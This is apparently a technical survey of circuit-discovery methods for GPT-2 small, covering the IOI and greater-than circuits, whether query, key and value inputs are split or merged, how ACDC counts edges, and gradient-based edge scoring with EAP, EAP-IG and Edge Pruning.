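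The circuit's 87% faithfulness score does not test the claims about queries, keys and values in the last column of the table, because Wang and colleagues computed it by replacing whole nodes outside the circuit and leaving all links between the remaining nodes intact. Only the path patching supports those claims. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. For some sets of heads, the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit is missing something the model can use.

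Later studies found the same order of discovery. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) repeated the procedure on a model with more layers. Patching the name movers' queries again revealed inhibition heads, and patching the values of those heads revealed induction and duplicate token heads. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same heads through the same two inputs in prompts where both names occurred twice.

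### How S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers

Let $f$ be the sum of what the S-inhibition heads write at "to", and $r$ the rest of the residual stream there. Leaving out layer norm and scaling, a name mover's score for an earlier position $j$ is

$$s_j = r^\top W_{QK}\, x_j + f^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$$

The second term is Q-composition. Suppose the first term is the same for "Mary" and the first "John", the second term lowers John's score by 2, and the head attends to nothing else. The softmax then gives Mary a weight of 0.88 and John 0.12. Without the second term, each gets 0.5, so the name mover copies both names equally and adds nothing to the logit difference, even though what it would copy from either position has not changed.

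The real heads behaved similarly. When Wang and colleagues patched the links from all four S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, attention to the first "John" rose and attention to "Mary" fell.

They also investigated what the S-inhibition heads write. One part identifies the repeated name, and another its position. By patching in outputs from sentences that kept, scrambled or reversed each part, they found that the logit difference was roughly

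$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

where $P$ is 1 if the position information is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 if the name information is intact, random or reversed. Position matters more. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) paraphrases the main part of the signal as an instruction not to attend to the first name, or to the second, depending on where the repeated name appeared.

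In a graph with merged inputs, all this becomes an edge from 8.6 to 9.9. Let $u$ be the clean input of 9.9 at "to" and $u'$ the input after patching the edge. The patch changes three vectors:

$$q' = W_Q u', \qquad k' = W_K u', \qquad v' = W_V u'$$

If the logit difference falls, the researcher can conclude that 8.6 affects 9.9. The result is the same whether 8.6 changes where 9.9 attends or supplies the information that 9.9 copies. With split inputs, the researcher can patch the query edge alone:

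$$q' = W_Q u', \qquad k = W_K u, \qquad v = W_V u$$

A fall in the logit difference now means that head 8.6 changes where head 9.9 attends. If patching the key and value edges doesn't lower the logit difference, the circuit can leave those edges out, and it then describes how 8.6 affects 9.9 as well as showing that they are connected.

Even when a graph merges each head's query, key and value inputs, separate nodes for each token position give some information about which input an effect runs through. The S-inhibition heads write at "to", which cannot change the keys and values at earlier tokens. The name movers attend mostly to those earlier tokens, so one could guess that the S-inhibition heads affect them through their queries. The same reasoning fails one step earlier in the circuit. The S-inhibition heads take both their keys and their values from the second "John", so one cannot tell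 from position whether an induction head helps them find that token or gives them something to copy from it.

### What follows from one edge for three inputs

For one source and one destination head, split inputs allow eight combinations of query, key and value edges, while merged inputs allow only two (all three edges or none). Every circuit in the merged graph therefore has an exact equivalent in the split graph, but most circuits in the split graph have no equivalent in the merged one.

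If a search over a merged graph keeps an edge because of its effect on the query, it also keeps the links to the key and value. Clean information then flows through all three links when the researcher tests the circuit, so the circuit may perform well partly because of links the researcher didn't mean to include.

When a graph merges a head's query, key and value inputs into one edge, effects of opposite sign can cancel. The same can happen to two opposing heads when a graph treats their layer as one node. The duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 help the model through the S-inhibition heads' values, but in the experiment on the keys, Wang and colleagues report what appears to be the opposite effect from the same two heads. Patching the merged edge would measure only the net effect, so a search could discard two links that each matter.

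Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed what separate inputs add when an explanation is incomplete. They tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers. On their scale, 0% means that a hypothesis predicts the model's loss no better than the claim that its two induction heads do not matter, and 100% means that it accounts for the loss on every token. They stated one hypothesis for each input:

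- The value depends only on the attended token, which reaches it directly from the embedding (64.1%).
- The query depends only on the current token, also directly (48.7%).
- The key depends only on the previous-token head (about 53%).

All three hypotheses together scored 28.2%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then let other first-layer heads pass on information about the same tokens. The value hypothesis rose to 86.2% and the query hypothesis to 72.6%, but the key hypothesis reached only 55.8%, so the key seemed to be the weak part of the account. One first-layer head attends to several recent tokens, which lets the model match phrases longer than one word. Including those tokens in the query and key raised the combined score from 48.6% to 55.2%.

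The largest remaining error came from an induction head that also copies words because they have appeared before. To do this, the head needs the attended token itself in its key, and adding the paths that carry it there brought the score to 73.5%. A graph that merges each head's query, key and value inputs can't represent any of the three starting hypotheses, because each hypothesis lets a source reach one of a head's inputs but not the others.

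### The greater-than circuit

The hand search for the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small began with components that have only one input. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, searched for the circuit with prompts about the year a war ended. In the corrupted prompts, the first year ends in 01, so almost any continuation is valid. The full model scored 81.7% on their probability-difference metric.

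Hanna and colleagues treated both attention heads and MLP layers as nodes. They patched each node's direct path to the logits and found that MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 mattered most. They then worked backwards through those MLP layers from the last. To test a source that acts through layer 10, they simultaneously patched its path through layer 10 directly to the logits and its path through layer 10 and then layer 11, because layer 10 affects the answer both ways. They didn't have to choose between query, key and value inputs at these layers, because MLP layers don't have them.

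This search found seven heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the start year and strongly raise its logit. MLP layers 9 and 10 then raise the logits of the years after the start year, and layer 11 favours roughly the next 50 years. When everything outside the circuit received the corrupted prompt, the score was 72.7%.

Hanna and colleagues stopped tracing at head 9.1. They explained that the head's queries, keys and values would need separate treatment, "a complicated task best avoided in the MLP-centric analysis". Stopping there suited their question, which was where the model makes the comparison. However, the 72.7% figure does not show how the heads find the year, because the heads still received clean inputs in that test.

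In an appendix, they found that corrupting the heads' values destroyed the circuit's performance, while corrupting the queries and keys reduced it by 15%. They traced the values to the first four MLP layers and three heads in layer 0, and found that mostly the same components influence the keys. They set aside the different components that influence the queries. Their extended circuit scored 71.5%, but its queries received clean information from the whole model, so the score cannot show which components the queries need.

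That gap became a problem when Conmy and colleagues later turned the circuit into a list of edges. Including an edge from every earlier component that could feed the heads' queries would have made query edges more than half of the circuit, so as a compromise they connected only the early MLP layers to the queries.

### The case for merging and the case for splitting

Merging a head's query, key and value inputs means fewer tests are needed to trace them. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small can read from 108 earlier heads, so tracing its inputs at one position takes 108 path patches if the inputs are merged and 324 if they are split. Automated searches also need fewer tests with merged inputs. When Conmy and colleagues ran their algorithm on IOI with merged inputs, it finished in 8 minutes on one graphics processor and returned nine heads, all of which Wang and colleagues had found by hand. That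 is a good result for a researcher who only wants to know which heads take part.

Merging a head's inputs can also keep a weak connection in the circuit. Suppose that a search drops any edge whose removal lowers performance by less than 0.05, and that a source contributes 0.03 through each of a head's three inputs. If the effects add up, removing the merged edge lowers performance by 0.09, so the search keeps it. With split inputs, the search removes the three edges one after another.

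Simpler diagrams are a weaker reason to merge the inputs, because a researcher can search with split inputs and combine the arrows afterwards. After a merged search, the researcher cannot recover which input each arrow used. The main argument for splitting is that explanations of circuits such as IOI and induction depend on this information. In IOI, for example, a merged graph would show that an S-inhibition head affects a name mover, but not that it does so through the name mover's query.

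Wang and colleagues limited the number of tests by choosing in advance which inputs to trace. This works only if the choice is right, and they never patched the name movers' keys. Later evidence supports their choice. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranks earlier heads by their contribution to each input, and S-inhibition heads rank first for the name movers' queries but only tenth for their keys. Few tasks have been studied closely enough for researchers to choose inputs this confidently in advance.

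Some graphs only partly separate the inputs. Conmy and colleagues' version of the IOI circuit connects each pair of heads either through the query or through the key and value together. This separates the position where a head writes from the positions it reads, but does not show whether a previous-token head helps an induction head find a token or gives it something to copy. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026), a study of models whose activations have been rounded to save memory, instead groups the query with the key and keeps the value separate. Its edges distinguish where a head attends from what it copies, as the QK and OV matrices do. They would show that S-inhibition heads and previous-token heads both act on attention, but not that S-inhibition heads do so through the query and previous-token heads through the key.

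## 2023: the graph of the first automated search and how its edges are counted

A program that tests every edge needs the complete list of edges before it starts, whereas a researcher tracing a circuit by hand can decide at each step which inputs to patch next. The list that Conmy and colleagues made for GPT-2 small when they built ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) has 32,923 edges. Other researchers give 32,491 for the same model. One short formula gives both totals, as well as the size of the graph when a researcher merges inputs or heads.

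### The nodes of the graph

The graph begins with one node for the embedding, which is the residual stream entering layer 0 (the sum of the token and position embeddings). It ends with one node for the residual stream after the last MLP layer. The final layer norm and the unembedding come after that node, so an edge "to the logits" ends at the vector from which the model computes the logits.

Each head and each MLP layer needs separate nodes for what it reads and what it writes. The code that Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) released for *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* runs on ACDC's graph and uses these nodes:

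| Node | Number in GPT-2 small | Place in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | source |
| Query, key and value inputs | 432 | destinations |
| Queries, keys and values | 432 | inside the heads |
| Head outputs | 144 | sources |
| MLP inputs | 12 | destinations |
| MLP outputs | 12 | sources |
| Final residual stream | 1 | destination |

The 432 query, key and value inputs are copies of the residual stream. Each attention layer has 36, three for each of its 12 heads. These 36 are identical in an ordinary run, but patching one leaves the other 35 unchanged.

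The graph has 157 sources and 445 destinations. An edge joins a source to a destination if the source's output is already in the residual stream when the destination reads it.

### The search algorithm

ACDC starts with the whole graph $G$ as its current subgraph $H$ and visits the nodes in order from the final residual stream back to the embedding. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time:

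1. It replaces what the edge carries with the value from the corrupted prompt, which gives a smaller subgraph $H_{\text{new}}$.
2. It runs the model and measures the KL divergence between the full model's output distribution and that of $H_{\text{new}}$, averaged over the prompts.
3. It removes the edge permanently if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

The researcher sets the threshold $\tau$, and a lower threshold keeps more edges. During the search, a destination $d$ receives

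$$u_d = \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{kept}} s_{\text{current}} + \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{removed}} s_{\text{corrupted}}$$

where $s_{\text{current}}$ is the source's output in the same run. This differs from its clean value once the search has removed edges further back.

The threshold $\tau$ limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. Suppose the divergence is 0.20 and $\tau$ is 0.05. If removing an edge raises the divergence to 0.23, the search leaves that edge out, and the next test starts from 0.23. A thousand removals that each add 0.001 would raise the divergence by 1, though each increase is far below the threshold.

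The order of the tests can also change the result. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model in which two heads each output 1, and an MLP layer computes

$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$$

from their outputs $x$ and $y$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1. When ACDC sets $x$ to zero, the result stays at 1, so it removes that edge. When it then sets $y$ to zero, the result falls to 0, so it keeps that one. The circuit contains whichever head ACDC tested second, although the two play the same part. ACDC normally tests later layers before earlier ones, and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones within a layer. On a two-layer model that continues repeated text, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits by taking the heads within each layer in ascending order.

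Each test takes one forward pass, as Atkinson and Prakash (2024) point out in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, so the number of passes grows with the number of edges. If a head has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing it receives can affect the output, so the edges into it can be removed without a test.

### Counting the edges

Take a model with $L$ layers, numbered from 0, and $H$ heads in each. Every layer adds $H$ head outputs and one MLP output to the stream, so the number of sources before layer $l$ is

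$$s_l = 1 + (H+1)\,l$$

where the 1 is the embedding. Each of the layer's $3H$ query, key and value inputs receives an edge from all $s_l$ sources. The MLP layer also reads the heads in its own layer, so it receives $s_l + H$ edges. The final residual stream receives one edge from every source in the model. The total is

$$E = 3H\sum_{l=0}^{L-1} s_l \;+\; \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}(s_l + H) \;+\; 1 + (H+1)L$$

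with

$$\sum_{l=0}^{L-1} s_l = L + (H+1)\,\frac{L(L-1)}{2}$$

For GPT-2 small, $L$ and $H$ are both 12, and the sum of the $s_l$ is $12 + 13 \times 66 = 870$. This gives

$$E = 36 \times 870 + (870 + 144) + 157 = 31{,}320 + 1{,}014 + 157 = 32{,}491$$

About 96% of the edges end at a head's query, key or value. They are also concentrated in the later layers. The heads in layer 0 can read only the embedding and receive 36 edges in total, while the heads in layer 11 receive 5,184.

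*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) also gives 32,491 edges. It defines the nodes as attention heads and MLP layers, which would also fit a graph with merged inputs. But each head must have three separate inputs, because merging them would give only 11,611 edges.

They also warn that testing edges one at a time scales poorly, because a larger model has more edges and each forward pass takes more compute. The largest term in the formula grows roughly with $H^2L^2$. A model with twice as many layers as GPT-2 small and twice as many heads per layer would have 506,629 edges, nearly 16 times as many.

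### Why ACDC's total is higher

ACDC's total of 32,923 edges exceeds the formula's count by 432, which is three for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. In Syed and colleagues' code, each head has separate nodes for its query, key and value inputs and for the query, key and value vectors it computes from them. The code labels the link from each input to its vector "direct computation". Counting these three links per head gives the extra 432 edges.

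The software also has "placeholder" links, which connect a head's query, key and value to its output, and an MLP layer's input to its output. These links complete the chain through each component, but they are not candidates for removal and are not included in the total. Miller and colleagues count neither type of link in AutoCircuit, their edge-patching library. They note that the two libraries therefore report different numbers of edges for equivalent graphs.

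ACDC's edge totals for two smaller models provide a check on this count. Both models have only attention layers, so the MLP terms disappear and the number of sources before layer $l$ becomes $1 + Hl$.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Edges between components | Links inside heads | ACDC's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 32,491 | 432 | 32,923 |
| Model for the induction task | 2 | 8 | 257 | 48 | 305 |
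| Model for the docstring task | 4 | 8 | 1,281 | 96 | 1,377 |

Separate nodes for the token and position embeddings would not explain the edge counts. They would add one edge to every destination, giving totals of 32,936, 306 and 1,378, which are close but do not match.

The extra links do not let the search express any new circuit. Removing the link into a head's query has the same effect as removing every edge into the query input, since both give the head its corrupted query. The links can still save time, because the search works backwards and reaches each link before the edges behind it. For a head in layer 11, one successful removal makes 144 further tests unnecessary.

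Links inside heads make up only 1.3% of the edges in GPT-2 small, so whether a researcher counts them hardly changes the reported share of edges in a circuit. In the two-layer model they make up 16%, so the choice matters more.

### GPT-2 small with fewer nodes or inputs

The same formula also works for coarser graphs. Merging each head's inputs replaces $3H$ with $H$ in the first term, and treating each attention layer as one node is equivalent to setting $H = 1$. If only the heads are nodes, the MLP terms disappear, as they did for the attention-only models. The counts below exclude the links inside heads.

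| Nodes besides the embedding and final stream | Inputs | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | split | 32,491 |
| Heads only | split | 29,089 |
| Heads and MLP layers | merged | 11,611 |
| Whole attention layers and MLP layers | split | 613 |
| Whole attention layers and MLP layers | merged | 325 |

The graph with 11,611 edges merges each head's query, key and value inputs. It still shows which heads take part and which heads they read from, but not which of the three inputs a link acts through.

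If each attention layer is a single node, the graph has 325 edges and a search needs a hundredth as many tests as it would with a node for each head. But the search has to keep or discard all 12 heads in a layer together. The 26 heads in the IOI circuit are spread over 11 of GPT-2 small's 12 attention layers, so a circuit that included them all would contain 132 of the model's 144 heads. The graph also can't separate heads that have different jobs in the same layer. Layer 10 contains one name mover, one negative name mover and four backup name movers, and they would share one edge to the logits.

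Splitting the input of each whole attention layer into queries, keys and values raises the edge count to 613 and shows which of the three an earlier component affects. It does not show which heads are affected, so it cannot identify an induction head in a layer with 11 unrelated heads.

Making the heads the only nodes removes few edges because most edges run between heads. The MLP layers become part of those edges, as in the path patching of Wang and colleagues, so a circuit can't include or exclude an individual MLP layer. Each edge also becomes harder to test. A program can normally calculate a patched input by subtraction, but *How to do patching fast*, a blog post about AutoCircuit, notes that this shortcut fails if the edge contains MLP layers, because the program must recompute them.

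### The eight-minute run and the longer ones

The best-known picture of an ACDC circuit comes from the merged graph. In one IOI run on this graph, Conmy and colleagues used 50 sentences from one template, a threshold of 0.0575 and one NVIDIA A100 processor. The run took 8 minutes and returned nine heads. Their released library supports only split inputs, so it can't repeat that run without changes.

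A run on the split graph, at a much lower threshold of 0.00398, kept 443 of the 32,923 edges. It recovered the negative name movers, which the merged run had missed, but also many heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Because the threshold also changed, comparing the two runs does not show which differences came from splitting the inputs.

Runs that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours. The larger number of edges explains only part of this, since the split graph has 2.8 times as many edges as the merged one, which would lengthen an 8-minute run to about 22 minutes if every test took equally long. The rest of the slowdown depends on how the software patches edges. On a two-layer model with half a million parameters, Miller and colleagues found that the official ACDC code slowed down greatly as it kept more edges, while AutoCircuit's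 running time stayed the same.

AutoCircuit stores the outputs of all sources together and assigns each edge a 1 if it is patched and a 0 if it is not. At each destination, it multiplies these numbers by the differences between corrupted and current outputs and adds the results to the input. The amount of arithmetic does not depend on how many edges are in the circuit. AutoCircuit also avoids recomputing layers before the patched destination, so the comparison measures more than this one improvement. Faster patching shortens each test, but ACDC still has to work through the list of edges.

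### Turning hand-found circuits into edge lists

To evaluate ACDC, Conmy and colleagues needed circuits that researchers had found by hand, written as sets of edges in the same graph. Those researchers had described groups of heads and the main links between them, so converting their descriptions into edges required deciding whether each pair of nodes was connected by an edge in the circuit.

**IOI.** The IOI list has 1,041 edges. Conmy and colleagues joined every head in one class to every head in the next. The code in auto_circuit's *Ioi official*, which follows their definition, makes it possible to count the links between heads:

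| From | To | Input | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 previous-token heads | 4 induction heads | key and value | 16 |
| 4 induction heads | 4 S-inhibition heads | key and value | 32 |
| 3 duplicate token heads | 4 S-inhibition heads | key and value | 24 |
| 4 S-inhibition heads | 13 name movers of all kinds | query | 52 |

These come to 124 edges. Wang and colleagues found that each source in the first three rows acts mainly through either the key or the value. The list includes both, so half of those 72 edges go beyond what they reported. The list also connects the S-inhibition heads to the eight backup name movers, which act mostly when the main name movers are missing. A search that leaves the main name movers intact is therefore unlikely to keep those edges.

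Most of the remaining edges run to or from MLP layers, because the direct paths that Wang and colleagues patched could pass through any MLP layer between two heads. Comments in the auto_circuit library describe most of these edges as probably unimportant, so it also offers a version that removes every MLP edge except those to or from the MLP in layer 0, which is widely considered the most important in GPT-2. The documentation describes this second version as a very rough attempt.

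When Conmy and colleagues tested the 1,041 edges, the circuit had a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model on the same prompts.

For the greater-than circuit of Hanna, Liu and Variengien, Conmy and colleagues connected the MLP layers within each group to one another but did not connect attention heads within a group. Where one group feeds a group of heads, they included the query, key and value edges.

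The list leaves out most of the possible edges into the queries of the heads that find the start year. Connecting every earlier source to the query of a single head in layer 9 would take 118 edges. auto_circuit's *Greaterthan official*, which is based on the ACDC code, instead links that query to the nine MLP layers before it and the circuit's three heads in layer 0. It also links those MLP layers to one another. The list has 262 edges in total. On the same prompts, the circuit scored 72% on the probability-difference metric and the full model scored 84%, so the omitted query edges and any other missing parts lowered the score by at most 12 percentage points.

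The third circuit, docstring, comes from a four-layer attention-only model that predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak had identified eight heads and suggested the important links between them, but they had no software for testing individual edges. Conmy and colleagues reconstructed 37 edges from their description, leaving out heads 0.2 and 0.4, which do not matter for these prompts. Their graph combines all token positions, so it can't show that head 1.4 has different functions at two positions.

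Conmy and colleagues compared this list with circuits that ACDC found. A negative logit difference means that a wrong variable name scores higher on average than the correct one.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| The eight heads with all their connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| The hand-found edge list | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
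| ACDC, KL divergence, $\tau = 0.095$ | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, logit difference, $\tau = 0.067$ | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, $\tau = 0.005$ | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The 34-edge circuit closely resembles the hand-found one, but neither reproduces the behaviour. The 98-edge circuit reproduces it much better and also outperforms the eight heads with 464 edges. A search result can therefore closely match a reference list because both omit the same things. ACDC also identified a role for head 1.0, which Heimersheim and Janiak had added to improve performance without knowing where it belonged.

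### How ACDC scored against the lists

Conmy and colleagues then treated the search as a yes-or-no decision about each edge. They varied the threshold and plotted the share of listed edges that ACDC kept against the share of unlisted edges it kept by mistake. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect search and about 0.5 for guessing.

| Circuit | Corrupted prompts, KL divergence | Corrupted prompts, task metric | Zeros, KL divergence |
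|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |

With corrupted prompts and KL divergence, ACDC scored higher on all three circuits than two other methods that rank or select nodes. But with the task's own metric, it scored barely above chance or below it on IOI and greater-than. This is partly because a circuit can score better on a task metric than the full model, so the search favors removing components that lower the correct answer's logit, such as the negative name movers.

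The size of the graph makes high scores look better than they are. Suppose a search found all 262 greater-than edges and wrongly kept 1% of the other 32,661. Its ROC curve would be nearly perfect, but it would return 327 wrong edges along with the 262 right ones.

One greater-than run avoided that problem. It kept only 68 edges, all on the list, which covered all five groups of components in the hand-found circuit. It also left out 194 listed edges. Conmy and colleagues caution that the hand-made lists probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones, so we can't tell from the score how many of the 194 are necessary.

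## 2023 to 2024: graphs built for gradient scores and learned masks

ACDC runs the model again for each edge it tests. In 2023 and 2024, researchers found two faster ways to search the same graph, both based on gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge from one backward pass, and Edge Pruning learns a mask that keeps or removes each edge. Both work because each destination's input is a sum of separate source outputs.

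### Scoring every edge in three passes

A gradient measures how fast a metric changes as an activation changes. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, used gradients as a linear approximation to patching, and Syed and colleagues applied the idea to every edge in ACDC's graph. Patching the edge from source $s$ to destination $d$ changes the destination's input $u_d$ by $s_{\text{corrupted}} - s_{\text{clean}}$. If $M$ is the metric, the estimated effect is

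$$\text{score}(s \to d) = (s_{\text{corrupted}} - s_{\text{clean}})^\top\, \nabla_{u_d} M$$

where $\nabla_{u_d} M$ is the gradient at the destination's input on the clean prompt. This input is the stream before layer norm, so the backward pass also goes through the destination's layer norm. If the metric is logit difference, a negative score means that patching the edge should lower it. The researcher averages the scores over many pairs of prompts and keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

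All edges into a destination $d$ have the same gradient, because $u_d$ is a plain sum and a small change $\delta$ on any incoming edge changes $u_d$ by exactly $\delta$. Edges out of the same source $s$ also share a source difference. GPT-2 small has 157 sources and 445 destinations, so 602 vectors at each token position are enough to score all 32,491 edges. One forward pass on each prompt gives the source differences, and one backward pass on the clean prompt gives the gradients.

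A single matrix product then gives all the scores. If the rows of $\Delta$ are the source differences and the rows of $G$ are the destination gradients, $\Delta G^\top$ contains a score for each of the 69,865 source-destination pairs. The researcher discards the pairs in which the destination can't read the source.

Like patching by subtraction, this shortcut fails in a graph of heads alone, where an edge can pass through MLP layers.

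### Split and merged inputs in a small example

Suppose a model has a two-dimensional residual stream, an embedding $e$, a head $f$ in layer 1 and a head $g$ in layer 2. Switching to the corrupted prompt changes the embedding by $(1, 1)$ and the output of $f$ by $(2, -1)$. The table gives an invented gradient for each destination after $f$ and the resulting scores.

| Destination | Gradient | Score of edge from $e$ | Score of edge from $f$ |
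|---|---|---|---|
| Query of $g$ | (−0.4, 0.2) | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Key of $g$ | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Value of $g$ | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Final residual stream | (−0.5, 0.3) | −0.2 | −1.3 |

For example, the edge from $f$ to the query of $g$ scores $2 \times (-0.4) + (-1) \times 0.2 = -1.0$. Six vectors (two differences and four gradients) give all eight scores.

If the graph merges the inputs of $g$, one vector $u$ feeds its query, key and value. By the chain rule, the gradient at $u$ is the sum of the three separate gradients:

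$$\nabla_u M = \nabla_{u_Q} M + \nabla_{u_K} M + \nabla_{u_V} M$$

Here the sum is $(0.2, 0.4)$. The merged edge from $e$ to $g$ scores 0.6, and the merged edge from $f$ to $g$ scores $2 \times 0.2 - 1 \times 0.4 = 0$. The edges from $f$ to the query and key of $g$ have the second and third largest absolute scores when inputs are split, but the merged edge from $f$ to $g$ has the lowest, so the search drops it first.

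The zero may be a poor estimate of the merged edge's effect. Attention scores depend on the product of query and key, so a linear approximation omits the extra effect of changing both at once.

### Where the estimates go wrong

Syed and colleagues compared EAP's circuits with the edge lists found by hand. EAP matched the lists better than ACDC on IOI and greater-than, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on docstring. EAP's scores for individual edges were less accurate than these results suggest. On the docstring model, which was small enough for them to patch every edge, the scores explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects. Based on the line of best fit, the real effect was about half the estimate.

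The worst errors they examined were on edges from the embedding. As they moved the value on such an edge gradually from clean to corrupted, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the slope at the start overstated the total change. They attribute this to a mixture of two embeddings being an abnormal input for the model.

Gradients can also understate an effect, particularly on edges that change where a head attends. Suppose a name mover head gives "Mary" an attention score 4 higher than "John" only because of what the S-inhibition heads add to its query. The softmax then gives "Mary" a weight of 0.98. Removing that contribution would lower the weight by 0.48, to 0.5. But the softmax is nearly flat at 0.98, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.07.

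This may help explain why the edges out of S-inhibition heads had an average score of only −0.02 in the IOI results of Syed and colleagues. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports that EAP failed to recover all four S-inhibition heads when only a small share of edges was kept. More generally, *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two kinds of failure that make attribution patching miss important components.

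Every EAP score is zero if the metric is KL divergence from the full model. With nothing patched, that divergence is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero. EAP therefore needs a task metric such as logit difference, even though ACDC generally works better with KL divergence.

### EAP-IG: gradients from blended inputs

Hanna and colleagues, in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, kept the source differences and the graph but changed the gradient. Their method, EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients), averages the gradient over $m$ runs whose input embeddings lie between the corrupted embeddings $x'$ and the clean embeddings $x$:

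$$\text{score}(s \to d) = (s_{\text{corrupted}} - s_{\text{clean}})^\top\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{u_d} M\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

With $m = 1$, this is EAP. To see what averaging adds, suppose the embedding is a single number $x$ and the metric is $\min(x, 1)$, with $x = 2$ on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0. The gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0. With five steps, EAP-IG takes gradients at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, which are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, and multiplying by the difference of −2 gives −0.8, closer to the real effect of −1. The gradient of KL divergence is also non-zero on blended inputs, so EAP-IG can use that metric.

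Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks with GPT-2 small. They rescaled faithfulness so that 0 is the model's performance on corrupted prompts and 1 is its performance on clean ones. They also built circuits from the actual patching effects that both methods estimate.

| Task | Example of a prompt and answer | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | "… John gave a bottle of milk to": "Mary" | EAP and EAP-IG level off at 0.6; real patching exceeds 0.8 |
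| Gender bias | "The nurse said that": "she" | EAP and EAP-IG both exceed 0.8, but trail real patching up to 500 edges |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17": 42 or higher | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of": "Albania" | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet": "are" | EAP's circuits fail completely below 1,000 edges; EAP-IG's do not |
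| Hypernymy (naming a category) | "diamonds, and other": "gems" | At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence reaches 1, EAP about half that |

On subject–verb agreement, EAP failed largely because it did not give a high score to the edge from the embedding to the MLP in layer 0. This edge is essential for high faithfulness, and the other methods scored it highly. EAP's circuits also contained many heads with no incoming edges. Such heads receive only corrupted inputs and add nothing to the circuit, so the researchers removed them along with their outgoing edges. This left EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges with no edges at all.

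To avoid selecting unconnected parts, Hanna and colleagues started from the logits and repeatedly added the highest-scoring edge that led into a node already in the circuit, rather than taking the highest-scoring edges overall. Every node then has a path to the output, although some may still lack a path from the input.

EAP-IG's scores correlated with real patching effects more strongly than EAP's did, with correlations above 0.8 on every task. But EAP ranked the full list of edges more accurately, and EAP-IG agreed better with real patching only on roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for a small circuit. The intermediate steps seem to matter less than taking the gradient at a second point, since averaging the gradients from just the clean and corrupted prompts worked about as well on every task except subject–verb agreement.

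### Edge Pruning: a separate mask for every edge

EAP and EAP-IG score each edge while the rest of the graph is intact, so they can't tell whether an edge becomes important once others are gone. In 2024, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead trained all the edges together. They left the model's weights unchanged and gave each edge a mask $z_{sd}$ between 0 and 1, which mixes the source's current and corrupted outputs:

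$$u_d = \sum_s \big( z_{sd}\, s_{\text{current}} + (1 - z_{sd})\, s_{\text{corrupted}} \big)$$

A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 patches it. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the full model and the masked one, while a penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a target that rises during the run. At the end, the software rounds every mask to 0 or 1.

Differentiating this sum shows how the method relates to EAP. For any loss $\mathcal{L}$,

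$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{sd}} = (s_{\text{current}} - s_{\text{corrupted}})^\top\, \nabla_{u_d} \mathcal{L}$$

When every mask is 1, this is EAP's score for the same loss, with the sign reversed. Edge Pruning recalculates it at every training step, while many other edges are partly or wholly patched.

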